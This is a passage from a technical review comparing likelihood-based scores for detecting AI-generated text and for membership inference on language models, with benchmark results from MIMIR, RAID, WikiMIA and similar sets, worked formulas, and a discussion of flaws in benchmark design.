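The rows from Cui and colleagues include many edited texts, which lowers the figures for both stand-ins. Fast-DetectGPT also had too many false positives when it reached 60.3%, 21 among the 7,521 human texts.

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since a Llama pair with 1 billion parameters beat a Gemma pair with 2 billion. Baidya and colleagues also found that a larger model did no better with plain perplexity. On ChatGPT's answers, GPT-2 Small had an AUROC of 0.910, while GPT-2 XL, with about 13 times as many parameters, had 0.892.

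A stand-in model works a little better when it is related to the model that wrote the text. Using Llama-3.2-1B, IRM reached an AUROC of 0.994 on text from Llama-2-70B, above its average of 0.972 for all four generators. With the Gemma pair, Liu and colleagues got particularly good results on PaLM 2, which like Gemma is a Google model. But nobody has published a rule for predicting which stand-in will work, so an auditor has to try several on labelled texts like the ones being examined and set a new cut-off for each stand-in.

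### How well do these detectors work on recent models?

Many of the encouraging results concern old generators. DetectRL contains text from GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Baidya and colleagues' cross-architecture benchmark, released in March 2026, mostly covers ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. They paired 23,363 human answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, and 15,000 with Mistral's, then matched lengths to within 20% so that detectors couldn't rely on word count. In the ChatGPT set, the median perplexity under GPT-2 Small was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. With a gap that large, perplexity alone gives an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.93, depending on the reference model and the dataset.

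Even with the same generator, results depend heavily on how the benchmark was built. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-4o's texts is 0.832 in one collection and 0.989 in another, though both collections draw on WritingPrompts, a set of human stories.

The hardest test so far is in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, by Nakajima and Mizuno (2026). They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed. Each of 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, condensed every abstract into key points and then wrote a new abstract from them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. The main problem is the scores rather than the cut-off, because they ranked machine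 abstracts above human ones only slightly more often than chance.

A likely reason is that the content came from a person. The key points contain the names, findings and technical terms of the original, and the detector scores these without the prompt that supplied them. Evidence from the Chinese benchmark of Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.867 when the prompt described only the task, 0.794 when it included the key content of a human text, and 0.752 when it also specified the conventions of the genre. The AUROC of log-likelihood fell from 0.758 to 0.694 over the same steps.

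Newer methods also did not always score higher on that benchmark. On Chinese texts that continued a human opening, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.725, slightly below plain log-likelihood, while Binoculars scored 0.874. A newer method, SpecDetect, scored 0.895, the highest of the ten methods that needed no training. The other Chinese benchmark, by Qing and colleagues, includes text from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Qing and colleagues found text from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, particularly hard to detect.

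Su and colleagues tested a mixture of old and recent generators, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on ten kinds of English text and a collection of rewrites. For every older detector, they used the cut-off that worked best on the test data itself. With a single cut-off for all texts and the Gemma stand-in, plain likelihood was right 64.2% of the time and Binoculars 72.0%. With a separate cut-off for each kind of text, the figures were 83.6% and 84.7%. Knowing the kind of text thus removed most of Binoculars' advantage over plain likelihood. Its correction seems mainly to make different kinds of text comparable, which helps a platform that receives all of them much more than someone who marks only one type of essay.

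### Are trained classifiers better?

A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled human and machine texts and need not compute token probabilities. It usually detects far more machine text than scoring does when its training data resemble the texts it has to judge. *MELD* (2026) reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, GLTR caught 45.6% of machine texts, Binoculars 69.5% and its own classifier 99.4% on the unaltered part of RAID, a 2024 English benchmark with eleven generators. Cui and colleagues trained a smaller classifier, DeBERTa-v3, on RAID and set a stricter false-positive limit of 0.1%. On their mixture of edited and unedited texts, it caught 82.8% of machine texts and Binoculars caught 41.3%. Each wrongly flagged 7 of the 7,521 human texts, but the classifier's errors were clustered enough that Cui and colleagues could not rule out a false-positive rate above 1% in one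 of the eight genres.

Competitions show the same order. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that in the 2025 PAN contest, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were the kind of baseline entrants had to beat, and many leading entries were fine-tuned classifiers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ran seven detectors at fixed cut-offs on texts from eight model families. The commercial detector Pangram was right 98.2% of the time and GPTZero 90.9%, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were both below 89.7%.

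Classifiers lose much of this lead outside their training data. Bao and colleagues trained theirs only on ChatGPT's answers to questions, and the best averaged an AUROC of 0.824 on other benchmarks, compared with 0.901 for Binoculars. Baidya and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on Mistral's. It still ranked the texts well, with an AUROC of 0.974, but its accuracy at the usual cut-off fell from 97% to 80%. It wrongly flagged around 40% of the human texts as machine-written, which accounted for nearly all its errors.

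Broader training data can help. Qing and colleagues trained detectors on Chinese texts from seven models, and the detectors also worked on texts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had left out of the training data.

It is less predictable how long such a detector will keep working. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on the abstracts in their study, again with a false-positive rate of 1%. Classifiers trained on rewrites from the version being tested caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Those trained only on earlier versions from the same company caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Those two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors, so an institution could compare word frequencies after each release to see when a detector needs testing again.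 In the same study, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

Despite these severe failures, a classifier that is out of date for one model can still be excellent on most others, whereas the likelihood methods Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did badly on all 23 versions. The case for scoring under a reference model is strongest when the auditor has human texts for setting the cut-off but no labelled machine texts to train on.

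An auditor can also ask a general-purpose model to judge a text directly, without training a detector. Su and colleagues tested this with models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and found them at least 20 percentage points less accurate than a small classifier trained to explain its verdicts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the best closed models matched trained detectors when a user simply asked them. Their false-positive rates were near zero on 9,687 human documents in English, though the rate rose on more recent human texts. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with one of these models, Sol, and $376 with Pangram.

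## How does scoring test whether a text was used in training?

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts. The simplest membership test, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues published in 2018, therefore scores a text under the target model and flags it if the probability is high enough. The test uses the average surprisal per token, which developers call the *loss*. This is the log-likelihood score from detection with its sign reversed, so a low loss is evidence of membership. Researchers call the test an attack (the "loss attack") because a method that finds a copyrighted article in the training data could also find a patient's medical record.

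In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried the loss attack on an image classifier they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack could therefore confidently rule out membership but could not establish it, which is what a publisher must do to prove that a developer used its articles. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report power at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. At 0.1%, the loss attack caught no members, because the pictures with the lowest loss are easy for any competent model.

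### Correcting for how predictable the text is

The reference and zlib corrections both come from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues looked for memorised passages in GPT-2's output. The first subtracts the text's loss under the reference model from its loss under the target, and the second divides the target's loss by the text's compressed size. As with the loss attack, lower scores suggest membership. Suppose a nursery rhyme has a loss of 1.5 under the target and 1.6 under the reference model, while an obscure pamphlet has losses of 3.4 and 3.9. The loss attack ranks the rhyme as the more likely member. The reference scores are −0.1 for the rhyme and −0.5 for the pamphlet, so the reference correction ranks the pamphlet first. The zlib correction has a similar effect without a second model, because a repetitive rhyme compresses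 well and dividing by a small size raises its score.

A reference model that has not trained on the same texts is hard to find, because developers collect much the same web pages. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested eight reference models with a 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia as the target. On Hacker News discussions, the AUROC ranged from 0.453 to 0.565 depending on the reference model, and averaging the scores from all eight also performed poorly. StableLM, the best overall, was trained on data that overlapped heavily with Pythia's. Duan and colleagues suspect it worked because its training set was much larger, so it predicted non-members about as well as Pythia did without fitting the members as closely.

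Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens, needs no second model. It keeps only the lowest k%, usually 20%, and a higher score suggests membership. The idea is that most texts contain a few words that a model would be unlikely to predict without having trained on them. However, a surprising word may simply stand at a position where many words are possible. Min-K%++ adjusts for this by standardising each log-probability before it averages the lowest k%:

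z_t = (log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ_t) / σ_t

μ_t is minus the entropy at that position and σ_t is the standard deviation of the surprisal there, as in Fast-DetectGPT, which pools every token in the text instead of only the lowest k%. Suppose two tokens each have a surprisal of 4. One is a surname after "My neighbour is called", where the entropy is also 4, and the other interrupts a set phrase where the entropy is 0.5. Min-K% treats them alike. Min-K%++ gives the surname a score of 0 and the other token a clearly negative one.

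### LiRA and its shadow models

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, replaces these guesses with a measurement, which requires training more models. The auditor trains *shadow models* that imitate the target, some with the text x in their training data and some without it, and records the loss of x under each one. The two groups of losses give two bell curves, so the auditor needs to estimate only four numbers, the mean and variance of each. The score compares the heights of the curves at the loss that x has under the target model M:

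LiRA score = density of Loss_M(x) under the "in" curve / density of Loss_M(x) under the "out" curve

Suppose the shadow models trained with x have an average loss of 2.8 on it, the others average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.8, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the same losses would give a ratio of only 1.13, because models that had never trained on x would often have a loss near 2.8. A plain reference score would be the same in both cases, 0.2 lower than average.

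On image classifiers, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. It is harder to use on language models because shadow models take so long to prepare. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) reports that preparing eight shadow models with 2.8 billion parameters each took 110 hours. The shadow models also need to resemble the target. At a false-positive rate of 1%, shadow models from the Pythia family identified 72% of members when the target was a larger Pythia model, 52% when it was an OPT model and 11% when it was Llama-7B.

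Before 2025, nobody knew whether the weak results on large language models came from using attacks that needed less compute or from the models themselves. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, as reported in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web texts. Each text was therefore in the training data of about half the models, and the same 128 shadow models could be used to test every text in the pool. Doubling the number of shadow models to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

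When the target model was trained for a single pass over an amount of data suited to its size, LiRA's AUROC was always below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, but it did not fall steadily with size. Training texts were easier to identify when they were repeated. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half of its data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

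These figures are close to the best an auditor could hope for in that setting, because Hayes and colleagues had the target's exact design, its training recipe and the pool its data came from. Even so, verdicts on individual texts were unstable. For many members, LiRA had a near 50% chance of identifying them correctly, and the verdict could change with the order in which the model processed its training data. Longer texts and those processed late in training were easier to identify.

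A membership test can detect training texts that a model would almost never reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 713 were members, meaning they had been used in training. Even for the most exposed member, someone who prompted the model with the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the next 50.

The 713 also depends on half the pool being members, and the share may be much smaller in a real audit. If a test has 10% power at a 1% false-positive rate, reducing the share of members in the pool from 50% to 1% lowers the share of members among flagged texts from 91% to 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of flagged items that are members, fell substantially under realistic assumptions of this kind when the target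 model generalised well. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank items by risk.

### Results on MIMIR

Researchers who can't train shadow models often compare cheaper attacks on MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. Members come from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. A filter removes non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training set. Koike and colleagues ran the attacks against Pythia-12B, with the 70-million-parameter Pythia as the reference model, and obtained these AUROCs:

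| Attack | Wikipedia | Pile CC (web pages) | PubMed Central | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.540 | 0.836 |
| Reference | 0.585 | 0.545 | 0.541 | 0.436 |
| Zlib | 0.567 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.857 |
| Min-K% | 0.578 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.834 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.552 | 0.824 |

On prose, no correction adds more than about 0.04 to a score that starts barely above chance. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the large training set and the single pass over it, which leave little trace of any one document. They also found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member appear in the Pile's training data. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the loss attack's AUROC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for a Pythia-12B trained on deduplicated data. They warn against using the filtered set as a benchmark, because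 the filter selects the non-members least like the training set.

A similar effect may explain why membership seems so easy to detect on GitHub. Copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags recur across code, and GitHub non-members have an average overlap of 76.9%. Duan and colleagues speculate that the standard filter therefore removes most ordinary code from the non-members and leaves unusual code. This code would have a high loss under any model, so the loss attack could separate it from the members without detecting any effect of training.

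The same conjecture would explain part of the drop in AUROC from the reference correction. If the leftover code is also hard for the reference model, subtracting the two losses cancels the difference between the groups. That would lower the AUROC to about 0.5, but not to 0.436. The rest of the drop may be due to the reference model's small size. Even a 70-million-parameter model can predict boilerplate, so the 12-billion-parameter target has little room to improve on it. On unusual code, the larger model may have a much bigger advantage, which would look like evidence of membership in the reference score. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an auditor could do so by repeating the comparison with a reference model closer in size to the target.

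MIMIR also shows that these attacks can miss lightly edited copies of training texts. Duan and colleagues replaced single tokens in member texts with random ones and applied cut-offs that flagged between 1% and 10% of real non-members. The loss attack flagged none of the edited texts. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the reference attack at the 10% cut-off flagged 4% of the arXiv papers and 8% of the Wikipedia articles. So if a developer trained on a lightly edited copy of an article, testing the original could easily fail to detect that.

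### Can a test succeed without the model?

Several papers had reported much better results, with AUROCs of about 0.8 on large pre-trained models. Most of these papers chose members and non-members after the model's release. WikiMIA, for example, takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Any model trained between those dates should have a lower loss on the older pages, if only because the newer ones mention people and products that did not exist when it was trained.

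In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how much of this success required a model. They built "blind" classifiers that look only at the text and compared them with the best published attacks on eight datasets.

| Dataset and measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, power at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
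| BookMIA, AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books, power at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month, power at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next, power at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The blind classifiers outperformed the membership tests on all eight datasets. On WikiMIA, extracting the dates mentioned in each text gave 52.3% power, and a classifier based on word counts raised that further. For the first arXiv comparison, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if everything it cited was from before 2022, and this produced no false positives. Narrowing the date gap between members and non-members to a month did not fully remove the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name associated with a conference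 deadline that month.

The published attacks may still have detected a training effect, but these datasets cannot show whether they did, because an attack could reach the same score by picking up the date. Duan and colleagues measured the effect of dates directly, using Wikipedia articles created after August 2023 as non-members. The AUROC of the reference attack on Pythia-12B rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and the source of the members were the same. When they set the cut-off so that the attack flagged 1% of the new articles, it flagged 7.5% of non-members from the original period. An auditor who calibrated on recent articles would therefore falsely accuse the developer far more often than intended.

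In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences of this sort in six datasets, which more than ten papers had used. They recommend random assignment, such as by using the official training and test splits of open models or planting random strings in documents before anyone trains on them.

Even in MIMIR, the training and test documents may differ systematically. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) defends the benchmark by pointing out that the Pile's creators shuffled the documents before splitting them. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that later filtering undid some of that randomness. Deduplication removes one of two copies of a rare document if both land in the training set, but keeps both if they land in the test set, because the filter compares test documents only with the training set. They cite a word-count classifier that reached an AUROC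 of 0.86 on some of the splits without querying a model.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled its training examples and saved copies of the model along the way. For a copy saved at step 97,000, examples from before that step are members and later ones are non-members, so the split is random. Four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on it. The attacks did hardly better across five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Loss scored between 0.506 and 0.513, and zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++ all scored between 0.489 and 0.502, with standard errors of about 0.013. These results are averages over the whole Pile, so some part of it, such as GitHub, could still be vulnerable.

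Recorded speech has even more features that can reveal which dataset it came from, such as microphones and background noise. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two models whose training data is public. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, their attack on one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, had an AUROC of 0.938. A blind classifier that used only acoustic features scored 0.998. They also tested the attack on pairs of training sets from different collections, and it separated some pairs perfectly even though every recording was a member. On SPGISpeech and Clotho, two collections where the blind classifiers were close to chance, the attacks scored between 0.489 and 0.524.

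Dong and colleagues tested for memorisation by replacing the sound with silence, noise or a synthetic voice. The attacks then performed at about chance, and the researchers conclude that the models remember particular pairings of a voice with its words. But the clearest drops were on VoxPopuli and NSynth, where an acoustic classifier had an AUROC above 0.6 without using the models being tested. Replacing the sound would also have removed the acoustic differences this classifier used, so the experiment does not show whether the attacks on these two datasets had detected memorisation or those differences.

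A blind classifier that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because failure shows only that the features someone thought of do not separate the two groups. On GigaSpeech, the attacks scored 0.876 and 0.905, and the best blind classifier scored 0.789. The gap could come from memorisation or from a difference in the recordings that a simple classifier missed.

### Why fine-tuning is easier to audit

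Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, often for several passes, so each text affects the model more than it would in the original training. The model before fine-tuning is also a natural reference, because it has the same tokenizer and general knowledge. A difference between the two models' scores should therefore come from the fine-tuning.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use this reference for an attack called EZ-MIA. For each token, they calculate how far fine-tuning moved its log-probability:

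δ_t = log p_tuned(x_t | x_<t) − log p_base(x_t | x_<t)

They then discard every position where the tuned model's top candidate is the actual token, because the base model usually predicts those tokens well too. At the remaining "error positions", the score is

EZ = sum of the positive δ_t / sum of the sizes of the negative δ_t

Suppose the changes at five error positions are +0.3, +0.2, −0.1, +0.4 and −0.2. The upward changes add up to 0.9 and the downward ones to 0.3, so EZ is 3. Doubling every change would leave EZ at 3, but the sum of the changes would double from 0.6 to 1.2. A text therefore does not get a higher EZ just because its probabilities moved a lot in both directions.

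The attack needs one pass through each model and no further training. Across three datasets and three models, its average AUROC was about 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the plain reference score and 0.65 for loss. It identified 66.3% of the Wikipedia passages used to fine-tune GPT-2, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The loss and zlib attacks don't use a comparison with the base model, which may be why they did so much worse.

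The fine-tuning method affects detection as much as the choice of attack does. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles, EZ-MIA detected 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A negative result on a LoRA model is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use a text. The auditor also needs the base model, which outsiders will not have if the company has never released it.

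### Combining evidence over a document

Most of the tests above use short excerpts, such as 128 tokens for EZ-MIA and at most 200 words for MIMIR. A publisher usually wants to know about whole books or papers, which offer much more evidence. But averaging scores over a whole book can hide this evidence, because a model may have retained only a few passages, perhaps the ones that other websites quote.

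Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split each document into chunks and calculate several scores for each chunk, including perplexity and Min-K%. A logistic regression turns these into a single measure of evidence, with weights learned from documents whose membership the auditor already knows. To combine the chunks, they use the Cauchy combination, which gives extra weight to extreme values. In its usual form, it takes a p-value for each chunk, the probability of evidence at least this strong from a non-member, and computes

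T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p_j))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

If nine chunks have p-values of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.001, T is 31.8 and the combined p-value is 0.01. Averaging the ten p-values would give 0.45 and hide the one striking passage. The method also works well when chunks are not independent of one another, which is always the case for passages from the same book.

To judge whether the document's score is unusual, Niu and colleagues compare it with the scores of held-out documents that the developer is known not to have used. If b of n such documents score at least as high as the suspected one, the standard p-value is (1 + b)/(n + 1). For a whole collection, they test whether the suspected documents' scores are distributed differently from those of the held-out documents. This can reveal many small effects that are too weak to show that any single document was used in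 training.

To name individual documents, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false accusations on the list. It sorts the p-values of the m suspects, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the permitted share, and flags the k documents with the smallest p-values. This takes a lot of held-out material. With 60 held-out books, for example, no p-value can be below 1/61, so with 105 suspects and a permitted share of 5%, the procedure would flag either at least 35 of them or none.

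The guarantees also require the held-out documents to be exchangeable with the suspect ones, meaning that only chance would distinguish the two groups if the developer had trained on neither. One of the four case studies uses BookTection, which compares 105 suspect books published by 2021 with 60 non-members published in 2023, so a low p-value could reflect a book's age. Das and colleagues left BookTection out of their tests because they expected it to have the same flaw as BookMIA, where word counts alone were enough to tell the two groups apart. The case study on arXiv papers is sounder because it uses the Pile's own training and held-out sets. Niu and colleagues also calculate how much a given departure from exchangeability can raise the error rates, but an auditor would have to know the size of the departure to use that bound. A publisher can avoid the problem by choosing at random, before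 publication, which of several comparable documents to hold back.

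## Does a method built for one task work on the other?

The best methods for detecting machine-written text also tend to be among the best for finding training data, but they are much less accurate at the second task. Many membership tests also flag machine-written text that the target model never trained on. How well imperfect versions of the ideal score transfer between the tasks can't be predicted from the theorem that gives both tasks the same ideal score, so researchers have had to test this by experiment.

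### Fifteen methods on two benchmarks

Koike and colleagues ran fifteen methods on both tasks. They used seven membership tests, five detectors and four simple baselines (loss, rank, log-rank and entropy), counting the membership test Neighborhood and the detector DetectGPT as one method because they are the same calculation. For membership, they tested five Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on the five kinds of prose in MIMIR. For detection, they used eight kinds of text from RAID. Three of the generators were open models (GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat and Llama-2-70B-Chat), so the researchers could score each of their texts under the model that wrote it. They scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 under small open models instead.

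They then ranked the methods by average AUROC on each task and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.66 across all the methods and 0.78 across the ten that did best on membership. Binoculars, a text detector, came first on both tasks.

The table averages their results over all the kinds of text and all the models. The detection column covers only the three open generators.

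| Method | Built for | Membership AUROC | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Detection | 0.545 | 0.999 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Detection | 0.544 | 0.994 |
| Min-K%++ | Membership | 0.543 | 0.984 |
| Min-K% | Membership | 0.537 | 0.990 |
| Reference | Membership | 0.537 | 0.631 |
| Zlib | Membership | 0.535 | 0.812 |
| Loss | Baseline | 0.534 | 0.973 |

Binoculars correctly ranks a pair of machine and human texts 99.9% of the time, but when one text was in a model's training data and the other wasn't, it ranks them correctly only 54.5% of the time. The second rate is of little use to a publisher who wants to know whether a model was trained on one article. The gap is large because a model generates a text by sampling every token, usually a probable one, while a single training pass over a text changes the model's probabilities for it only slightly.

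Binoculars' first place on membership also means little, because it leads Fast-DetectGPT by less than 0.001. On the largest Pythia model, Fast-DetectGPT is ahead, with 0.582 against 0.575. A new sample of texts could easily change the order. The ranking leaves out code because the researchers wanted to compare the two tasks on ordinary prose. On GitHub files with the largest model, Binoculars scored 0.817, behind zlib at 0.857 and DC-PDD at 0.876.

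Still, the three methods at the top of the membership column all compare the surprisal of the actual tokens with the surprisal expected under a model's predictions at those positions. This helps in detection because it corrects for unusual subjects, and it may help with membership for the same reason. Binoculars has a further advantage over the plain reference method here. Koike and colleagues took its second model from a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, so it was probably trained on most of the members too. The reference method subtracts the second model's surprisal at the actual tokens, which is lower if that model has memorised the text. Binoculars uses the second model only to calculate an expected surprisal, so memorisation should affect it less.

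Transfer is less reliable when the auditor can't run the generator. With a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters as the stand-in, plain loss averaged 0.977 on ChatGPT's texts but 0.722 on GPT-4's. ReCaLL, a membership test, compares a text's log-likelihood with and without a prefix of known non-members. Koike and colleagues adapted it to detection by using human texts as the prefix. With the smallest Pythia model they tested as the stand-in, ReCaLL had an AUROC of 0.974 on GPT-4's scientific abstracts, better than Binoculars at 0.945. On GPT-4's Wikipedia-style articles, its AUROC was 0.229, which means it usually ranked human articles as more machine-like than machine ones.

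Koike and colleagues released their code as MINT, a suite that runs all the methods on both tasks. People who design membership tests can use it to check whether an existing text detector already does better.

### What if the non-members are machine-written?

Membership researchers need texts that a model certainly did not train on. Texts published after its release differ in date from the members, so some researchers have used newly generated text as non-members. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah tested how this affects the results. They took human-written members and non-members from MIMIR, with GPT-Neo 2.7B as the target model. They then had a language model continue the first 30 tokens of each non-member to at most 200 tokens, and used the continuations as the new non-members while keeping the target and the members the same.

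These are the AUROCs on Wikipedia articles:

| Source of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (the target) | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
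| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

With text from Llama 3.1, the AUROC of the loss attack fell from 0.657 to 0.198. In about 80% of comparisons, a generated text that GPT-Neo had never trained on looked more like training data than a real training text did. For Min-K%++ on text generated by GPT-Neo itself, the figure was almost 98%. Min-K%++ depends on the most surprising tokens in a text. Sampling from a model rarely produces tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, whereas human writers use such tokens regularly, even in texts the model trained on.

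The loss attack did worse on Llama 3.1's text than on the target's own, so a low loss does not identify the author either, because a different model can write text that GPT-Neo predicts easily. The starting figure of 0.657 may also overstate how well the attack works, because Naseh and Mireshghallah chose subsets with little overlap between members and non-members. In earlier tests on Pythia, that choice had made non-members artificially easy to recognise.

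A publisher could make the same mistake in a real audit if it set the cut-off using its old, human-written articles and then tested recent ones that its staff drafted with a chatbot. The new articles would have a low loss under the target even if the developer had never trained on them, so the test would flag far more of them than its stated false-positive rate allows.

### Why the reference correction works on some machine text

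The pattern is different in the table's reference column, where the AUROC stays close to the 0.606 for human non-members when the text comes from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or GPT-3.5. It falls to 0.409 with Pythia's text and to 0.061 with the target's own text.

This is roughly what the likelihood ratio predicts. Let M be the target, R the reference model and G the model that wrote the text. KL(G‖M) is the extra surprisal from predicting G's text with M instead of with G itself. If the program samples from G without sharpening its probabilities, then

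average of log P_M(x) − log P_R(x) over G's texts = KL(G‖R) − KL(G‖M)

A high value looks like evidence of membership. If M and R predict G's text equally well, the two terms cancel, however predictable the text is. If G is the target itself, KL(G‖M) is zero and only KL(M‖R) remains. This is positive unless the two models are identical, so the average ratio favours the target on its own text, whichever other model the auditor uses as the reference.

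Suppose that at every position M gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while R gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On text sampled from M, the log ratio averages 0.085 per token. Over 100 tokens the expected total is 8.5, a likelihood ratio of about 5,000 in favour of membership, even though nobody trained on the text. On text from a different generator with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the log ratio would average −0.003 per token.

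Pythia's intermediate result fits this account, because Pythia and GPT-Neo both trained on the Pile and probably make similar predictions. But Naseh and Mireshghallah do not name their reference model, so readers cannot check how closely it resembles each generator. On arXiv papers, the reference method scored between 0.761 and 0.924 on text from the other four generators and 0.430 on text the target itself generated.

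This seems to conflict with the results of Koike and colleagues, where the reference method came last at recognising text from the model that computed the scores. Both results are possible because a detector needs the ratio to be higher on machine text than on human text, not just positive. Koike and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as the reference, such as a 7-billion-parameter Llama chatbot for the 70-billion-parameter one. Two chatbots with similar training may predict each other's answers almost equally well, while the larger one predicts human writing better by a wider margin. On recipes from the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.126, which means the ratio was usually higher for the human recipes.

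### Why zlib is the exception

Zlib behaves unusually in both studies. In Koike and colleagues' experiments, it ranked tenth on membership but fourteenth on detection. In Naseh and Mireshghallah's, it was the only test whose AUROC stayed above 0.5 for every generator.

Machine text is more predictable than human text and also compresses better, which Koike and colleagues confirmed in random samples of 3,000 texts from each dataset. Dividing loss by compressed size therefore hurts detection. For example, if a human text has a loss of 3.0 and compresses to 500 bytes, and a machine text has a loss of 2.4 and compresses to 400 bytes, both score 0.006, so the score can't distinguish them.

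Cancellation keeps machine text from standing out as predictable, which could help a membership test. Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that compression may make a test more robust, though they leave the reason open. But cancellation can only make machine non-members look like human ones, which would leave the AUROC near 0.623. With Llama 2's text as the non-members, it rose to 0.958, and on arXiv papers to 0.996. Only the non-members had changed, so the improvement cannot have come from better detection of training. The correction seems to have gone too far, making machine text look less like a member than human text does. In the example, this would happen if the machine text compressed to 300 bytes, which would give it a score of 0.008.

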